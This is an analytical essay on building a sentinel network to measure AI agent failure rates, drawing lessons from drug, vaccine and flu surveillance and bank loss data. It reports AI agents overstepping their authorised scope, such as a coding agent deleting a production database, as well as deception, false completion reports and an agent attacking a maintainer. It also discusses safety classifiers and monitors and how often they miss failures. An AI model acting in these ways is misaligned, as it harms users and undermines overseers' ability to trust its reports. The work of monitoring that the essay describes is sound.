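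The more likely cause is *confounding*, which arises when the groups being compared differ in some other way that affects the outcome. Among the Medicare patients, those on dabigatran tended to be younger and less often had chronic kidney disease. The FDA therefore matched each of them to a warfarin patient who had been about equally likely to receive dabigatran, given their age, illnesses and other medicines. The Mini-Sentinel query made no such adjustment, as the FDA (2012) noted when it released the figures. The query's patients were also younger overall, and the trial had already shown that dabigatran's extra risk of gut bleeding grows with age.

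Trial results agree with the Medicare study. Pooled, they show a 41% higher risk of gut bleeding on dabigatran, a contrast highlighted in the NHS's *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel*. Go, Singer and colleagues later studied matched patients in the Sentinel network. Their paper, *Outcomes of Dabigatran and Warfarin for Atrial Fibrillation in Contemporary Practice*, reports stroke and bleeding rates consistent with the trials. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study included 25,289 matched pairs and found no difference in bleeding outside the skull.

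Dabigatran patients in the Medicare study had fewer brain bleeds and fewer deaths, so the network was right to reject the general alarm. But the network's first result on gut bleeding was probably misleading. Having a denominator let it compare bleeding rates, but did not make the comparison fair. Comparing two AI agents carries the same risk. If companies try a new model on low-stakes tasks first and leave the old one running the payment system, the new model will look safer per task even if it is no more reliable.

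### Google's flu estimates

Google Flu Trends is probably the closest parallel in health to the Observatory's search of X, because it also used data that people produced online for their own reasons. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate flu levels from search queries. Its engineers tested the 50 million most common queries and kept the 45 that had best tracked figures from ILINet, the US network of sentinel clinics, between 2003 and 2007.

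ILINet collects weekly returns from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. It publishes results about a week after each reporting week ends and revises them for some weeks as late returns arrive. Google Flu Trends could publish within a day. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the two over ten flu seasons and found two serious failures in Google's estimates.

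In spring 2009 a new strain of influenza, H1N1, caused a pandemic. Flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of visits to ILINet clinics, while Google's search-based model estimated 1.5%. Over the whole wave, the model detected about 3% of the illness above the seasonal baseline that the clinics recorded. People may search differently in a spring pandemic than in an ordinary winter, and the model had been fitted only to ordinary winters. That autumn Google refitted it with data from the pandemic's first 20 weeks, and the new version reproduced the spring wave.

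The refitted model erred in the opposite direction in the winter of 2012/13, putting the peak at 10.6% of visits when ILINet had 6.1%, and three weeks late. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, starting long before the media scare that may have caused some of that winter's error. Google had meanwhile changed its search engine to suggest further searches and to offer possible diagnoses for symptoms. Either change could have increased flu searches even if flu itself had not increased.

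Estimates can correlate closely with the measured figures and still be wrong about their size. In the spring 2009 wave, the original model's weekly estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in ILINet's figures while missing nearly all the excess illness, because they rose and fell at the right times but by far too little. In 2012/13 the share was 90%, but the estimated peak was about 74% too high. A count of agent failures on X could likewise rise and fall with the true number for a year without showing how large that number was.

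*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that the critics went too far. Most had compared Google's estimates with ILINet's final figures, which are not available when the estimates are made. The paper compared both Google's estimates and ILINet's own first releases with the final figures. Outside 2012/13, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the first releases, so its estimates were worse but still had some use. In 2012/13, its error was 33 times that of the first releases.

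They then corrected each new Google estimate with a statistical model that also used the previous three weeks of data from both sources. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13, leaving it below the error in ILINet's first releases. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in nearly every region. The best system therefore combined a fast open signal with a slow monitored one, ILINet, which was needed to keep recalibrating the fast one.

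ILINet had one unfair advantage in this comparison because its own final figures were the benchmark. Those figures measure flu-like illness rather than influenza itself. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* cites studies in which between 20% and 70% of people with flu-like illness who took a laboratory test during the flu season had influenza. The clinics do offer a stable definition, applied in much the same way every week.

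### Two children in southern California

In the United States, laboratory work uncovered the H1N1 strain that Google's model missed. *Department of Defense influenza and other respiratory disease surveillance* describes the first two patients. One was a ten-year-old boy enrolled in a trial of a new diagnostic device at a naval hospital in San Diego. The other was a nine-year-old girl whose sample came from a surveillance project that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ran along the Mexican border.

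On 1 April 2009 the Naval Health Research Center found an influenza A virus in a sample that its tests could not assign to a known subtype. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* reports that, under the trial's protocol, the sample went to a reference laboratory in Wisconsin, which confirmed influenza A on 10 April but did not identify the subtype. A state laboratory got the same result on 13 April and sent the sample to the CDC, which identified a swine virus the next day. The CDC found the second case on 17 April.

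California's enhanced surveillance, a search for severe cases by 61 local health departments, began only on 20 April, according to *The epidemiology and surveillance response to pandemic influenza A (H1N1)*. It measured an outbreak that others had already found. Weekly counts of flu-like illness would not have detected the outbreak either, since two feverish children make no difference to a national percentage. Detection depended partly on luck, because one of the patients happened to be in a device trial, and partly on a standing rule that staff must forward anything they could not identify.

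Publicity can distort a monitored system too. Baxter (2010), in *Surveillance Lessons from First-wave Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, Northern California, USA*, followed the outbreak through laboratory tests, prescriptions, telephone calls and visits at the health system Kaiser Permanente. The records were complete, but public alarm may have affected the pattern of use they captured, because worried people call and visit more. Agent telemetry has an advantage because a trace exists whether or not anyone is worried. Sites would lose this advantage if they relied on employees to flag failures.

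A network of deployers could copy the forwarding rule. A site that finds an odd trace matching none of its case definitions would send it to a central team. That team might be the first to notice the same oddity in traces from three companies.

### Fifteen reports about RotaShield

Open reporting has also had successes, the best known of which is in vaccine safety. Since 1990 the CDC and the FDA have run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), to which anyone in the United States can send a report. The CDC also works with a group of large health systems in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links members' vaccination records to their medical records. These records show how many people received each vaccine and how many did not, so researchers can compare the two groups.

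RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, came into use in the United States in autumn 1998. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control groups. That difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label listed intussusception and officials watched for it.

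By 7 July 1999 VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, and in 12 of them the infant had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Whether 12 is a lot depends on how many cases would have occurred anyway. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the usual rate was roughly 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year, so the number to expect in the week after a dose was:

1,500,000 × (7 ÷ 365) × (51 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 15

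The reports therefore did not exceed the background. They were alarming because VAERS normally receives only a fraction of the cases that occur, and because so many of the reported cases occurred within a week of vaccination, mostly after the first of the three doses. Early data from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a member of the Datalink, also suggested a link but included too few cases to be conclusive. The CDC recommended suspending use of the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October.

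Two later studies confirmed the suspicion. In *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (2001), Murphy and colleagues at the CDC compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. The odds of the condition were about 22 times higher in the 3 to 14 days after a first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Kramarz and colleagues (2001) used Datalink records of 463,277 children, 56,253 of them vaccinated, and estimated one extra case for every 11,073 vaccinated.

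Reports to VAERS had raised the alarm within a year, but they could not have supplied that last figure, which a health ministry needs to weigh the harm against deaths from rotavirus. The alarm was also uncomfortably similar to the one about dabigatran. Both involved a new product, a label that named the side effect, and many reports with no comparison group. Nobody could have known from the reports alone that the vaccine alarm was right and the dabigatran alarm mostly wrong.

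### Clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The reports on the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine were much easier to interpret. By 12 April 2021 Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, and VAERS had six reports of women who had both a clot in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. The CDC and the FDA recommended a pause the next day. See and colleagues (2021) described 12 such patients in detail, all of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning.

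Fewer than one report per million doses was enough to reveal the problem because blood clots with low platelets are such a strange combination. Low platelets normally go with bleeding, so a specialist remembers a patient who has them along with clots and hasn't taken the drug heparin. European doctors had also just described the same syndrome after the similarly designed AstraZeneca vaccine, so American doctors knew what to look for.

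The Datalink recorded only about 483,000 Johnson & Johnson doses from the start of 2021 until mid-November. At the rate VAERS showed in April, that many doses would produce 0.4 cases, so the Datalink would most likely have found none.

The Datalink was useful for later questions, such as whether the other COVID-19 vaccines had similar problems. Klein and colleagues (2021) examined 11.8 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in the Datalink and found no significant increase in any of 23 serious outcomes, including clots in the brain's veins. Another question was whether the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after VAERS received about 100 preliminary reports of it that summer. Hanson and colleagues (2022) confirmed 11 cases in the Datalink after that vaccine. In the first three weeks after a dose, the rate was about 20 times the rate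 after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

Health authorities also counted doses as they gave them, so six VAERS reports could immediately be converted to a rate of six per 6.8 million doses. Open collections of agent failures lack a comparable count because no one publishes how many tasks people give each AI model.

### Losses that reach the newspapers

Banks face the same choice of sources when they estimate *operational losses*, the money they lose through fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and mistakes. They need to know how often very large losses occur, but no single bank has had enough of them to tell. Some companies sell databases of losses compiled from press and court reports. Many large banks also belong to ORX, a consortium founded in 2002. Members confidentially submit every operational loss above €20,000, along with their income, and receive the pooled, anonymised data in return.

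The public databases overrepresent big losses because these are more likely to make the news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks suffer 900 losses of between $1 million and $10 million and 100 that are larger, and that 10% of the first group and 60% of the second become public. The database will contain 90 of the smaller losses and 60 of the larger. An analyst who assumes it is representative will conclude that 40% of losses exceed $10 million, when the true share is 10%.

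De Fontnouvelle and colleagues, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, proposed a correction in *Capital and Risk* (2006). They suppose that every loss has its own hidden threshold for becoming public, and that the database contains the loss only if its size exceeds that threshold. Let x be the logarithm of a loss, f(x) the true distribution of losses and G(x) the probability that a loss of size x becomes public. The distribution that appears in the database is then:

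observed(x) = f(x) × G(x) ÷ ∫ f(u) × G(u) du

The integral in the denominator only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. For f they use an exponential curve, which statistical theory supports for the logarithms of very large losses. For G they use an S-shaped logistic curve. One parameter sets the size at which a loss has a 50% chance of becoming public, and another sets how sharply the probability rises around that size. They then choose the values that make the recorded losses most likely.

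One set of data can reveal both curves because G is nearly flat among the largest losses, so the rate at which these losses become rarer with size shows the shape of f. Extending f downwards predicts how many smaller losses there should be, and the shortfall in the database shows how many never became public. After this correction, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues still found that large banks would often need more capital for operational losses than they held against market movements.

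The correction's estimate of what is missing will be wrong if the exponential curve doesn't hold for smaller losses. The method also cannot detect underreporting that is equally common at every loss size. If banks concealed half of all their losses, large and small, G would halve everywhere, the factor would cancel in the formula, and the data would look the same.

ORX avoids most of this problem by design. Its data also leave out small losses, but the cut-off is known and is the same for every member, so a step at €20,000 replaces the unknown S-curve in the formula. Its anonymised records contain less detail about how each disaster unfolded, so a public account of a rogue trader is still useful to a bank that wants to imagine a similar case of its own. The banking comparison is weaker evidence than the medical ones because it covers only how the sources are designed, not which one proved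 right on a particular question.

A similar correction for public records of agent failures would need a measure of a failure's size that also determines how much publicity it gets. Financial cost might work for press reports of outages, but not for posts on X, where strange behaviour gets more attention than costly behaviour.

### What carries over to AI agents

In the medical cases, which approach works depends largely on the condition's background rate. Clots with low platelets almost never occur spontaneously, so six reports were meaningful evidence. Bleeding is routine among people on blood thinners, and thousands of reports showed little until someone counted the patients. Intussusception fell between these two, and open reporting gave the correct answer from evidence that could have been misleading. Monitored networks have been good at estimating rates and refuting false alarms, while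 open reporting has been good at catching rare, striking events.

Some agent failures resemble the clots in that people can learn from a report without a denominator, as they did when an agent attacked a software maintainer by name. Others, such as an unwanted deletion or a false report that a task is complete, are common enough that people would learn little from another hundred examples. A network is needed to find out whether a new model does these things more often than the last.

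Policy advice on AI has mostly started with open reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. The vaccine record supports open reporting as a first step, but also suggests backing it with a monitored network. VAERS was valuable partly because the Datalink could test suspicions raised by its reports against existing records. Mini-Sentinel worked in the same way when the FDA sent out its dabigatran query in August 2012, which covered prescriptions from 2010 and 2011. Deployers that kept their traces could do the same, applying a new case definition to past months of traces as soon as a worrying post appeared.

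The analogy is weak in at least two places. One is that disease surveillance can fall back on laboratory tests. ILINet tracks flu-like illness, which is a loose category, but swabs can show how many of those patients have flu, and the CDC identified the swine virus within a day of getting the sample. No comparable test shows that an agent overstepped its instructions. Someone has to read the trace and judge what the user wanted, and two careful readers may disagree.

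Agents also change much faster than medicines. A capsule of dabigatran contained the same compound in 2014 as in 2010, so the FDA could spend two years on a first answer and another year and a half on a better one. Several major models were released during the five months of the Observatory's study. A failure rate measured over fourteen months would average across several products, some of them already withdrawn. A new release can also reach every deployer in the same week. A serious new fault would then be easier to see because it would appear at many sites at once, but few sites would still be running the old model for comparison.

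The matched drug studies partly avoid this problem. They compared two drugs over the same period in similar patients, so neither rate had to hold steady for years. Deployers often run an old and a new model together for a few weeks when switching. If they recorded which model handled each task, and matched tasks by type and by the agent's permissions, a network could estimate the difference in failure rates before the old model was retired.

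## What each site records and how a failure is counted

A network can compare failure rates across companies only if every site records the same facts and defines failure the same way. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, gives cholesterol testing as a precedent. Early tests had too much error for researchers to compare populations. Researchers reliably linked cholesterol to heart disease only after the CDC had brought more than 500 laboratories onto a common reference method.

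AI monitoring has no equivalent yet. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. One of the main gaps was a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools, and one participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

### From trace to report

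If PocketOS had belonged to a sentinel network when its coding agent deleted the production database, the report would have started with the trace. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the entries in a trace, which it calls *spans*. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, requires a conversation identifier on every span so that its software can group the steps of one conversation.

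The trace has to include what the tools returned as well as what the agent wrote. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, treats an allegation that an agent never did what it claimed as invalid if the evidence contains no tool output.

Next, a detector searches the trace for signs of failure. A simple rule, such as flagging every call that deletes a storage volume, would have caught the PocketOS deletion, but it would also flag every intended deletion. A language model can do better by comparing the action with the instruction. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier, which decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary, because an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision.

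A person at PocketOS who knew the task would then read the flagged trace and apply the network's case definition for unwanted deletions. If the event met the definition, the reviewer would fill in a short record and send it to the network. The trace could stay at PocketOS.

### A minimal record

Nine fields would cover most of what analysts need. The right-hand column shows how PocketOS might have filled them in, based on the public accounts.

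| Field | What the site enters | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Also the agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor |
| Type of task | A choice from a fixed list | Software maintenance in staging |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent could reach, and what the user had authorised | Railway's API, with a token that also reached production |
| Autonomy level | Which actions needed a person's approval | None needed for the deletion |
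| Failure class | One or more choices | Change outside scope, wrong guess |
| Severity | Size of the harm, and whether anyone could undo it | 30-hour outage |
| How detected | Detector, user, supplier or outsider | By people, after the deletion |
| Outcome | Stopped, reversed or lasting | Railway later recovered the data |
| Exposure | Monthly tasks and tool calls | Not public |

Exposure differs from the other eight because it describes a month of activity rather than a single event. The site would send it even in a month without failures. The site would also have to split it by model, type of task and permissions, because a single total would allow the kind of confounding that probably distorted Mini-Sentinel's first figures on gut bleeding.

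For severity and permissions, the network could borrow from Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. The paper bases the need for monitoring on an action's stakes, whether it can be reversed, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. It counts deleting data as irreversible, but whether data can be recovered depends on the supplier, as Railway's 48-hour delay shows. Sites should therefore record whether someone could have undone the action in the system where it happened.

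Sites need to record the agent's autonomy for each task because it varies even within one product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

### What existing formats leave out

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* supplies names for recording the model, the tools and the steps of an agent's work in a trace. A later version added an event for evaluation results, so a site can record a detector's verdict with the trace. The site would have to add what the user had authorised and how much damage followed, because these are facts about the deployer's business.

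The scheme also does not supply exposure in the form a network needs. OpenObserve, another monitoring vendor, lists the scheme's metrics as token usage (the amount of text a model processes) and the duration of operations. A site could work out the number of model calls from the duration measurements, but not the number of tasks, because one task may involve a single call or several hundred.

The field names also keep changing. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier, and the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026. TrueFoundry gives the same status for the separate repository that now holds them. A network would have to choose one version and translate the others into it, or sites could report the same fact under different names.

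A more ambitious format appeared in July. Pei (2026), in *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution*, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is a first draft with no claimed implementation, and it expires in January 2027. Pei defines four kinds of record:

- An event is a single step, with the actor, the time and the status.
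- An anomaly is a detector's output, with a score and the suspicious events.
- An assertion is the result of checking a rule, such as a spending limit.
- A diagnosis names the step that caused the failure and the actor responsible for it.

Several details would suit a sentinel network. Each piece of evidence can be labeled as observed by a system, reported by the agent about itself, or derived later by somebody. The PocketOS agent's written confession, for example, would count as self-reported. The diagnosis also separates the cause from the symptom. If a planning agent passes on a bad instruction and a second agent follows it faithfully, the planner is the main suspected cause.

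The draft has no field for severity or harm, and no denominator for calculating failure rates. It uses "exposure" to mean an event that reveals a hidden defect, such as a failed test, not a denominator. Its six classes of failure range from misunderstood input to faulty verification. None covers deception, and the closest it comes to overreach is an ignored constraint.

Pei's advice on storage could make failure rates harder to calculate. Keeping every trace is expensive, so Pei recommends that systems decide what to keep after a task ends, based on whether there were anomalies or failures. This is sensible for diagnosis, but a site that kept only suspicious traces could not count its tasks afterwards or look for failures that the detector had missed. It would also need a running count of tasks and a random sample of ordinary traces.

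Tempest-Walters instead proposes recording every interaction, which supplies the denominator for a failure rate. Each record has eight fields: the task, the AI's conclusion, its justification, the risk level, two scores for agreement with policy and evidence, whether an expert overrode the AI, and what the expert did instead. This format suits a bank employee who asks an AI whether to approve a mortgage, but not an agent that acts on its own, because it has no fields for tools, permissions or the damage done. The proposal has no results at scale yet.

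### Deciding what counts

Agent failures fall into at least four overlapping groups. An agent *overreaches* when it goes beyond what the user authorised, and it makes an *error* when it attempts an authorised task and gets it wrong. It commits *deception* when it hides or misreports what it did. *User regret* means that the user is unhappy with the result for whatever reason. The PocketOS deletion was overreach because nobody had authorised it. It was arguably also an error, because the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

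Anthropic separates overreach from error by what the agent understood. An "overeager" agent knows the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve, while an agent making an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect. Anthropic also lists two other causes, hidden instructions from an attacker and a model pursuing its own goal. These distinctions help a developer choose a fix, but they are a poor basis for counting failures. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. A reviewer can see the attempted deletion but can only guess whether the agent knew the user might have meant the local copies.

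It is easier to judge what an agent changed than why. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on 69 families of tasks, each with 32 versions of the instructions, and its outcomes include safe success, acting on the wrong target and going beyond the scope. A reviewer can usually choose between these by comparing the result with the request. Clinics in the US influenza network similarly count symptoms and leave laboratories to identify the virus. A site could count the observable event first and enter its suspected cause in a separate field that allows several answers, including "unknown". The field would need to allow more than one because over half the cases in METR's catalogue involve both overreach and deception.

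This still requires knowing what the user authorised, which instructions often leave unclear. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code two versions of harmless tasks, differing only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code went out of scope in 17.1% of the tasks without the statement and in none of those with it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in three products, each tested on 128 tasks. Under the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 tasks ended with changes outside the scope, and none did once the researchers had written the scope down.

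Written scopes may therefore prevent failures with little effort, although Qu and colleagues suspect that agents given one are matching its wording instead of working out the limits for themselves. The finding means that two sites in a network could report very different failure rates for the same agent because one writes better instructions. The record should include the authorised scope, or note that nobody wrote one. Otherwise analysts could mistake a change in how people write instructions for a change in the model.

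*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* counts an unrequested action as a failure only if the developer visibly objects. Relying on objections avoids the question of scope and respects the user's judgement, since plenty of unrequested help is welcome, but it misses damage that the user has not noticed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, divides objections into corrections, rejections of the agent's work, and reports that something is broken. Corrections are the weakest sign of a failure, because they may only supply information that the user forgot to give.

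How often users object also depends on how they supervise the agent. Anthropic found that newer users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, perhaps because experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and watch for trouble instead. A failure count based on interruptions could rise as a company's staff gained experience, even if the agent stayed the same. User regret is worth recording because it can help detect failures, but it should not be the definition of a failure.

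A usable definition might count as a failure any task in which an agent changed, deleted, sent or bought something outside its authorised scope, or tried to. Reviewers will still disagree about some traces, so the network could send the same set to reviewers at several sites and measure how far they agree beyond chance before relying on their counts.

### Tasks, tool calls and near misses

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent answers customer emails and another rewrites software.

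| | Email agent | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tool calls per task | 5 | 200 |
| Failures | 2 | 2 |
| Failures per task | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Failures per tool call | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The software agent looks ten times worse when failures are counted per task, but four times better when they are counted per tool call. Both figures are correct. A manager deciding whether to hand over a task needs the per-task figure, while the per-call figure is closer to a measure of how carefully the agent takes each step. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy sampled tool calls from the company's API, and Anthropic warns that this gives extra weight to work that takes many steps, such as repeated file edits.

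Sites should report both numbers. For some failures, a third number is an even better denominator. Unwanted deletions, for example, can be divided by the total number of deletions an agent made. The network also has to define where a task begins and ends. One option is to count everything from a person's instruction, or a scheduled start, to the final result as one task, including work the agent hands to other agents. Without such a rule, a site that split its work among ten smaller agents could appear to have ten times the exposure.

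The same case definition can cover near misses if it includes attempts. The reviewer asks whether the action would have qualified had it gone through, and the outcome field records whether a safeguard, a person, a supplier's delay or luck prevented the harm. Similarly, a rule check in Pei's draft can return "approaching" as well as "pass" or "violation". An agent that has spent 95% of its budget would be approaching a limit, but it may be doing exactly what its user wants, so this result is better treated as a warning than as a near miss.

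A blocked action isn't automatically a near miss, because safeguards also block harmless actions. Counting affected tasks rather than blocks keeps one task from being recorded as several near misses. Anthropic's classifier, for example, lets an agent try another approach after a block and stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so counting blocks could add 20 near misses for a single task.

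Analysts should also add incidents and near misses together before looking for a trend in agents' behaviour. A company that installs a better safeguard will have fewer incidents and more near misses, even if its agents attempt the same things as before.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

The example network of 200 deployers has 10 million tasks a month and 100 serious failures. The earlier calculation left out false alarms. Suppose now that the sites' detectors have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%:

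true flags = 100 × 0.60 = 60

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 168 is a real failure. The assumed specificity is not especially low. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, and that rate is per call. If a harmless task had 20 such calls and the errors were independent, the classifier would flag about 8% of harmless tasks. It also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

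A stricter threshold produces far fewer alarms. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months and got about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. Even if every alert had been false, the false-alarm rate would be below one per 10,000 runs. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many failures both the monitor and the employees missed.

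Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags. The apparent rate, meaning the share of all tasks that the detector flags, is:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimate*:

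true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the detectors flag 10,060 of 10 million tasks, an apparent rate of 0.001006. The formula gives 0.000006 ÷ 0.599, or about 1 in 100,000, which is the right answer. But it works only because the specificity was known exactly. An error of 0.01 percentage points ruins it:

| Specificity used in the formula | Estimated failures a month |
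|---|---|
| 99.89% | −1,570 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 100 |
| 99.91% | 1,770 |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the formula produces a negative number of failures, which is meaningless, whenever the apparent rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is 0.6, which is large enough, but the numerator is a problem because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

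Better calibration can't realistically solve this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge after testing it on 70 positive and 94 negative examples. A test of that size could not distinguish a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99%. To reduce the standard error of the specificity to 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 100,000 failure-free tasks, and errors as large as those in the table would still be common. Even if the specificity were known perfectly, the number of false flags would vary by about 100 from month to month by chance, giving the estimate of 100 failures a standard error of about 167.

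The sites can avoid the problem by reviewing every flag. At ten minutes each, 10,060 flags would take about 1,700 hours, or a little over eight hours a month for each of the 200 members. The reviewers must be accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false flags would add 100 false cases to the 60 real ones. A second reviewer could remove most of the false cases with little extra work, since only about 160 confirmed cases would need a second reading.

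There is evidence that second readings are necessary. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one round of reviews, the first readers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second check that tried to refute them confirmed 85 and rejected 22. Quick human judgements may be no better than a machine's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports tests, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which the classifier did at least as well as manual review on every measure. Those tests involved ordinary users approving actions as they worked, so they are weaker evidence about trained reviewers with time to read a trace.

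### Finding what the detector missed

After people review the flags, the network has 60 confirmed failures. Dividing by the detector's sensitivity of 0.6 gives the true total of 100. To learn the sensitivity, the sites have to find out how many failures the detector missed, which they can't do from the flagged tasks.

Zhang and colleagues generated test conversations with the ordering agent and compared its automated quality check with a full human review. The check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch. In a second batch, which had 100 conversations, it flagged no defects, while people found 23. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot help in such a case, because an apparent rate of zero gives no information about the true rate.

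The AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the basket under "brand voice". The final check ignored these scores anyway and failed a conversation only for a technical fault or a broken fixed rule. A site could make the same mistake if its detector works well but uses categories that don't match the network's case definitions.

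Full human review was practical because defects were common. In the example network, the detectors miss 40 failures among nearly 10 million unflagged tasks, or one in 250,000. A random audit would have to cover 2.5 million tasks to find ten of them. At ten minutes per task, that would take more than 400,000 hours.

Auditing risky tasks more heavily takes much less time than sampling all tasks equally. Suppose half the missed failures are among the 1% of unflagged tasks in which an agent did something irreversible. Reviewing a random fifth of those 100,000 tasks would take each member about 17 hours and find about four failures, which implies 20 among all 100,000. Because the estimate rests on only four failures, the plausible range is about 5 to 51. Several months of audits would narrow it. The network would still need a small random sample of the remaining tasks, in case failures there were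 more common than assumed.

Planting known failures takes even less work. If a detector caught 60 of 100 planted cases, its sensitivity to such cases would be between about 50% and 70%. But invented failures may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions. The two sets involve different behaviour, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much easier invented failures are to catch, but it is a reason not to rely on planted cases alone.

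The sites would have to repeat these checks whenever the agents changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them. If a new model worded its tool calls in an unfamiliar way and the judge's sensitivity fell from 60% to 40%, confirmed failures would drop by a third with no improvement in safety.

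Detection costs money too. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to running the agent. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) recommend a cheap check on everything and an expensive one on whatever the first one flags. Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of a different set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. A sentinel site can save more by running its detectors overnight, because it only needs to count failures, not stop them.

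### Who can see the failure

Four kinds of company each hold part of the record. Model developers see the most activity. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy examined 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers, a broader sample than any single deployer could collect. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. But it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, so it saw isolated steps. It couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades were real or part of a test, and a customer's employee might have checked an action later without Anthropic knowing. The data also cover only Anthropic's own models.

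Makers of agent software, such as Anthropic with Claude Code, can see whole sessions. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. The maker knows what the user typed, which actions the user approved and when the user interrupted. It could also record the model, tools and autonomy level automatically. It is less likely to learn about failures that happen after the session, such as an approved change that brings down a billing system days later.

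Monitoring vendors can compare agents from different developers in a common format, but they see only what their customers send them. They might be the best source of monthly task counts. They would struggle to judge whether a deletion was a failure, because that depends on what the customer wanted.

Because the deployer knows what it wanted and what the damage was, it is the only one of the four that can reliably apply a case definition based on authorised scope. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research finding that developers don't know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors the use and shares what it learns. But deployers' logs are often scattered across systems, some deployers lack staff who can interpret them, and employees may use AI services through personal accounts that the company cannot see.

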